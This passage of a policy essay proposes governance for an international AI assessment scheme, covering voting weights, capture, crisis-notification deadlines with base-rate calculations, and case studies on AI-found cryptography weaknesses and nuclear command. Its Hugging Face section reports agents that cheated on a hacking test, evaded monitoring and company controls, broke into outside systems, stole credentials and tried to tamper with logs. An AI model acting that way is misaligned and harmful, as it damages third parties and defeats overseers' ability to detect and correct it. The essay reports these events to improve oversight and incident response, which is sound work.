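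Under the first rule, A, B and C together cannot block a motion although they pay 80% of the bill, while under the second, the twenty small states cannot block one even if they all agree. The double majority protects both groups, but more motions fail. This motion would fail even if B were barred from voting on its own case, because the states would still split ten to twelve.

Voting thresholds matter as much as weights. If the weighted rule required two-thirds, A would have a veto, since all the other states together hold only 55%. B could block a decision with C or with nine small states. A designer who wants to know which states control an organisation should look first at these blocking groups.

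Great powers have reasons to fear equal votes. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons body. Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to LB.ua's *МЗС* (2026), which quotes Ukraine's foreign minister. It is easy to defend keeping a state accused of using banned chemicals off the body that polices them, but a government that expects to be outvoted as Russia was may prefer never to join an AI scheme, and would then have no obligations to the assessor.

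Deadlock would be less likely if the assessor's finding took effect automatically unless a double majority rejected it. In the example, B's side has thirteen states but only 37% of the contributions, so it could not reject the finding. The finding would stand without any state changing its vote.

However, this reversal favours A. If the finding were against A, then A and eleven small states would have twelve votes and 56% of the contributions, enough to overturn it. B and the same eleven states would have only 36%. B would see this disadvantage before signing. One remedy is to ignore any part of a state's contribution above 25% of the total when weighting votes. A and B would then have equal weight, but A would be paying 45% of the costs for about 31% of the weighted vote, and might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a permanent seat on the budget committee.

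### Capture, deadlock and rival blocs

Companies are the most likely to capture an assessor, because they have the models, the money and the best-paid jobs. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that this may not be enough because of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board slowly changes its priorities without breaking a rule. Fixed terms, a waiting period before assessors can join a company they have tested, and yearly disclosure of outside income would slow the drift, but a company could still hire the best assessors as soon as the waiting period ended.

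The state that hosts the headquarters could capture the scheme too. An office in Shanghai or Washington would depend on the host government for visas and policing, and its staff would have families living nearby. States take the choice of seat seriously even in less sensitive fields. The cocoa agreement published by UNCTAD fixes the organisation's seat in London unless its council decides otherwise by a special vote. Singapore looks like a reasonable seat for the assessor. Its institute ran two of the Network's joint tests, its prime minister signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, and it trades heavily with both China and the United States. The operator could be based elsewhere.

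A scheme can be deadlocked before it begins. The constitution of the International Refugee Organization, reproduced in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, required at least fifteen states that together owed 75% of the main budget to join before the organisation could start. This prevented it from starting with many members and no money. In the 23-member example, the same rule would let A block the scheme by staying out. If B stayed out, the scheme could start only if all the others joined.

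The planned claims commission for Ukraine, a more recent case, cannot start until it has 25 ratifications and enough pledged money. Forty parties had signed its convention by mid-September 2026, but only nine states and the EU had ratified it, according to IRTAFAX's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про компенсаційну комісію для України*. The assessor could avoid such a wait by starting as a voluntary arrangement between existing institutes, with a treaty to follow. But a voluntary body would have no dues, no immunity for its staff and no recourse if a government told its institute to stop cooperating.

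Rival blocs already exist, and not every sign of them is a failure. Two pools that compete to offer poor countries better terms might do more good than one. Two assessors that contradict each other would be much worse, because each bloc would accept only its own findings. The practical test is to give a Chinese institute and an American one the same open model and the same procedure, and see whether they can reach the same result or explain why they differ. The friendly institutes needed several rounds to do this. If rivals could do it for a harmless subject such as school mathematics, the countries that already belong to both camps could build on that work.

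Most countries would still have no role in assessment. The institutes of ten members would set the procedures, and a standards board with trade penalties could impose them on countries that had no part in writing them. At WAICO's launch, António Guterres said that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO can claim better representation, since by one Chinese estimate its members cover nearly half the world's population. But a seat alone would not help a country without evaluators much, because its delegate would have to rely on others to interpret the tests. The pool could train evaluators from such countries and give them paid posts on the assessor's teams. Twenty of the 200 posts would cost $5 million a year, about 2.5% of the budget.

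## Using the pool and the assessments in a security crisis

Suppose the electricity network in State C fails in winter. Engineers find that AI agents broke into the control systems, and the press blames State B, whose companies make the model the agents seem to use. C's government has to work out whether B attacked it, criminals used B's model, or the agents escaped from a laboratory test. B may not know either. The scheme helps only if it gets reliable information to both governments before C retaliates, so each step needs a deadline.

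### The first day

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet government had kept silent about the accident for almost three days, until after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Under the convention, a state must tell the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" about an accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The convention sets no deadline in hours, and states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

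The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, are more exact. A state should assess an urgent report of disease within 48 hours. If the event might become an international emergency, the state then has 24 hours to tell the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO can also act on press reports and other unofficial sources, and a state it questions has 24 hours to give at least a first reply.

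Nobody can calculate how often states comply with the nuclear convention, because few accidents qualify and hidden ones leave no record. The known cases are not encouraging. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. French and German experts traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak plant there was the source, and no state reported a release. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so a state could have argued that the convention did not apply. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile range, several Russian stations in the network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data.

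States have also missed the deadlines in the health regulations. The WHO learned of the Wuhan pneumonia cases from public sources on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. China replied on 3 January, about a day late. The regulations also give a state that restricts travel 48 hours to report the measure and its reasons. By the WHO's count in early February 2020, about two-thirds of the countries that had restricted travel over Covid-19 had not reported doing so. Prompt reporting can also harm the state that reports. South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

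An AI scheme could copy the 24-hour limit, counted from when someone in a company or ministry notices the event. The trigger has to be something an engineer on a night shift can recognise, such as an AI system accessing a network or account without permission. A vaguer trigger, such as "a serious incident", would invite hours of argument. The notice could be short, giving the time, the systems affected and what the sender does not yet know.

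The assessor should also accept reports from victims, journalists and other states, and announce when a member has not answered its questions. To keep honest members from being treated as South Africa was, the rules could forbid cutting a state's share of the pool because of something it reported on time.

Many notices would concern minor events. A single report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Somebody would have to pick out the few notices about events that could lead to a confrontation between states.

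### Whether to believe the warning

Suppose 1% of alerts are real, and an assessor confirms 90% of the real ones but also 5% of the false ones. Of 10,000 alerts, 100 are real and 9,900 are false.

| Who has confirmed the alert | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Chance that the alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One assessor | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two independent assessors | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
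| Three independent assessors | about 73 | about 1 | 98% |

The calculation is shorter with odds, which start at 1 to 99. Each independent confirmation multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18, so they are 18 to 99 after one confirmation and 324 to 99 after two.

Requiring two confirmations also rejects more real alerts, 19 in every 100 instead of 10. The assessors should therefore keep rejected alerts on file and reopen them if new evidence arrives.

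These figures assume that the assessors make their mistakes independently. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that in some share of cases the second assessor simply repeats the first one's verdict, because both rely on the same software or the same briefing:

| Share of cases in which the second assessor repeats the first | Chance that an alert confirmed twice is real |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
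| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 25% |
| All | 15% |

If the two assessors share all their errors, the second opinion adds nothing. Even a 10% overlap in their errors removes much of its value, because assessors with independent errors would rarely both accept the same false alert.

Pooled testing tools make results comparable, but they also spread the same mistakes. For instance, two assessors who borrowed the lenient AI grader from the Network's second exercise could both clear a dangerous model. A sensible compromise is to use the common tools for routine testing but, in a crisis, to require the second assessor to use its own software, questions and graders, and preferably a different source of evidence.

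The scheme could use practice alerts to measure how much the two assessors' errors overlap. If it sent both assessors 1,000 alerts that it knew to be false, independent assessors with a 5% error rate would both confirm two or three of them. If both confirmed about 26, the second assessor would be repeating the first about half the time.

### Sending help

Help for C's engineers should not wait for either confirmation, because they need it whoever caused the failure. A second treaty from September 1986, on assistance after a nuclear accident, is a good model. States tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend, and the country that asks for help directs the work on its own territory. A pool could keep a similar list, with contracts and security checks completed in advance. C could draw its computing hours from the reserve, as a loan against its future share.

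Computing power would limit the assessors more than the engineers. Running the 30-day evaluation assumed earlier in three days would take 8,000 of the pool's 10,000 chips, so two assessors working separately would need 16,000. In a crisis, each would therefore have to run a test about a tenth of the size, using 800 chips for three days, and accept a less certain result.

### Sharing findings and agreeing measures

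The deadlines below are a starting point. The first comes from the health regulations and the rest are judgements.

| Time after the warning | What happens | If someone misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | The member reports, and helpers start work | The assessor announces that its questions are unanswered |
| 3 days | One assessor gives the states concerned a preliminary finding | The states wait for the other assessor |
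| 5 days | Another assessor reports separately, with its own tools | The grade stays "not established" |
| 7 days | The states concerned agree on measures that lapse after two weeks unless renewed | Each state acts alone and gives its reasons within 48 hours |
| 45 days | Reviewers publish the sequence of events, the errors and any changes to the rules | The reviewers publish what they have and list who withheld evidence |

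All members would receive the grade and a short explanation. The states concerned would also see the evidence, while only a few specialists would see anything that could help someone repeat the attack.

Acting on an alert is worthwhile when the probability that it is real, multiplied by the harm that action would prevent, exceeds the losses that action would cause. After one confirmation, the harm has to be at least 6.5 times the losses, and after two independent confirmations, about 1.3 times. C could therefore change its passwords, save its logs and ask B's companies to pause their hacking tests without waiting for anyone. Cutting B off from the pool should wait for the second independent confirmation, and even then about one such alert in four is false. A confirmed alert shows only that an attack of this kind took place. Testing B's model cannot show whether B's government ordered it.

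No one in the scheme could force C to wait. The UN Security Council is unlikely to take on that role soon, since, according to the Stimson Center, even the four members that issued a statement on AI in December 2025 took no position on how to govern it. The realistic benefit is that C's ministers could tell an angry public that a finding was due in two days.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

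Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into its systems while trying to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it.

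| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server. They block the routes they know of and resume hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
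| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it has reported to the police, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI's staff to stolen credentials that match ones Hugging Face has already replaced |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
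| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

A 24-hour rule with a plain trigger would have produced a notice by 28 June, 13 days before the break-in. The notice might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI did not yet understand what its agents were doing and the notice would have been one of many. The greater benefit would have come from OpenAI having to explain to an outsider why the test was still running. OpenAI has since changed its default so that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If only 1% of such alerts were real and each false one stopped testing for half an hour, the company would lose about 50 hours of testing for every real incident, which seems a small loss.

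The delay in identifying the source is easier to fix. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on 17 July, but they did not connect the two cases until 20 July, when they compared credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. With a common register, Hugging Face could have filed digital fingerprints of the stolen credentials on 16 July, and every developer could have checked its own records against them without anyone revealing a password. At best this would have saved about four days. The delay mattered little between two American companies, but if the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent those four days treating a runaway test as an American attack.

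The match was good evidence because each company had kept its own records. An outside assessor would have added little to OpenAI's admission, since companies rarely admit to attacks they did not commit. So the scheme should publish an admission at once. Waiting for two assessors to confirm OpenAI's announcement would have delayed it by up to five days under the timetable above, leaving other possible victims less time to check their systems. A week after the admission, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

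Existing public registers were not much help. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, is a machine-written summary dated 20 July that does not name OpenAI. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part, Thailand's national cyber agency relayed Hugging Face's original account in ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). Both seem to have relied on what Hugging Face had published.

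The response also showed that a pool should keep ready open models that defenders can run themselves. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading company-hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the attack records looked like hacking. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own machines. They estimate that this let them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) notes that an American company relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one.

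The pool's hosted models might have failed in the same way, because they would also have filters. Using them would also have meant sending live credentials to the pool's operator. A better option for emergencies is an open model that assessors have already checked and that victims can run themselves. Hugging Face recommends having one ready before an incident. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf wants defenders to have strong tools "within hours or even minutes", without a vetting programme, according to Republic World's *AI vs AI*. Attackers would also benefit from access without vetting, so vetting hospitals, utilities and national cyber agencies in advance looks safer.

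Large requests for computing power would be harder to meet. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. At $2 a chip-hour, that would buy 50 million chip-hours, which is all the 10,000-chip pool has left in a year after setting aside its reserve. The pool could supply enough computing to investigate an incident, but not to rebuild the victim's defences.

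A common mechanism could have corrected a weakness in the review stage, where OpenAI itself defined the scope of the incident. OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the incident between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had set. However, agents had been getting around OpenAI's controls since May and attacked its own systems until 19 July. In a dispute between states, the victim would want a say in the scope. Reviewers would also need the victim's records, because some agents had tried to tamper with OpenAI's logs.

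On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out 36 days after the admission, so a 45-day limit seems achievable even for a complicated case. The reviewers would have to allow for corrections. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends OpenAI's dated updates because they record what the company knew at each point. It also mentions that OpenAI treated other incidents involving Britain's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular as separate. Few details are available, but the scheme needs someone else to run the review if a test escapes from the assessor itself.

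### The cryptography findings of December

The second case involved a discovery, not an attack. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had told the government about weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to publish. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the public faces no immediate threat and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected.

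On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, according to Smout, in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The Record reported that the United States had briefed the agency. The value of this confirmation depends on what the briefing contained. If British mathematicians received the argument and checked it, they and the Americans are very unlikely to have made the same mistake by accident. If they received only the conclusion, the British statement adds no independent evidence. Whitehouse gave no specifics, so a government in Nairobi or Brasília cannot tell which they received.

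Mathematical claims are easier to check than claims about a model's behaviour. If an assessor wrongly confirmed one false claim in 1,000 instead of one in 20, a single confirmation would raise the probability that a claim is true from 1% to about 90%. A good first check may therefore be enough for a mathematical discovery, if someone outside the discoverer's government does it.

An assessor might be able to make that check without learning the method. It could encrypt new messages, keep the keys secret and give the companies a fixed time to read the messages. If the companies cannot yet exploit the weakness against full-strength encryption, the assessor could use shorter keys that the best published methods still could not break in that time. The companies could also file a dated cryptographic fingerprint of their written proof. Years later, reviewers could use it to establish that the discovery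 existed by that date and how quickly the companies reported it, which the public cannot judge today.

A common format for findings would also have reduced the confusion in the first week of December. On the day the NSA described a "significant threat", it also joined two other American agencies in stating that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam explains that the two statements were about different risks. Attackers cannot break well-built encryption widely today, but they can store intercepted messages and read them later. Anthropic had also just published theoretical work on the mathematics behind the newer standards. ITPro treated the government's advice as a response to that work, but Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports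 that a US official said it concerned a different discovery.

Separate grades for "can anyone do this now?" and "could anyone read today's messages later?" would have been clearer. Even then, governments would lack the most important number, the date by which someone could break their current encryption. A ministry that needs four years to replace its encryption and must keep its records secret for another twenty is exposed if that happens within 24 years. Nobody outside the small group that knows the details can estimate the date. Public responses differ widely. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch by mid-2027, while the NCSC kept its advice to complete the highest-priority work by 1 January 2031.

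Telling neighbouring countries about a nuclear accident does not make it worse, but a hint about which algorithm is weak could help a hostile mathematician find the flaw. If 30 more specialists learned the details, each with a 1% chance of leaking them, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one leak. It would also have been a mistake to wait for two foreign assessors before warning the public, because moving to the newer standards was already official advice. The 24-hour notice should therefore cover only the fact that a weakness exists and what to do about it. A few assessors could examine the details more slowly.

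The United States would probably not have taken such a discovery to a body that included China. It already has closer channels, such as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The NSA and its Five Eyes partners issued a joint warning about AI and cyber risk in June. American companies were also informed. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said he had been briefed but could not share all the details yet, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Other states could reasonably suspect that American spies had used the weakness in the months before the announcement, and there is no public evidence either way. Similarly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, US allies struggle to judge the White House's voluntary testing of AI models for cyber risks because the government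 discloses so little.

The best argument for American participation is that the next discovery may come from elsewhere. The two companies note that "American labs are not the only research labs". Under a common rule, a Chinese company that found a weakness would also have to warn the rest of the world. Agreeing to stop looking for weaknesses seems much less promising. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, but they appear to be continuing, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

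### Nuclear command

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment is not a treaty, and it does not cover software that shapes the decision by analysing satellite data or ranking threats. A president could have only ten minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation and still be formally in control.

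Shared assessment is hardest here, partly because there is so little time. An intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes, whereas the first deadline in the procedure above is one day. Secrecy is also an obstacle, as it is with other classified military systems.

The chance that an alert is real is also much lower. If one warning in 100,000 were real, two independent confirmations of the quality assumed earlier would still leave only about a 0.3% chance of a real attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because ground radar had not picked up any missiles. The radar helped because it did not share the satellites' error. If the same AI model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, that protection would be weaker.

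States could still exchange warnings without opening their systems. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of unexplained nuclear incidents and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems. The United States and China could use their planned line for AI incidents to report, in the same way, that warning software has malfunctioned or that an autonomous vessel has stopped obeying orders. They could also declare which steps in the chain of command they keep free of AI. Neither could check the other's declaration, but a malfunction notice would be easier to believe if it arrived before the other side had noticed anything.
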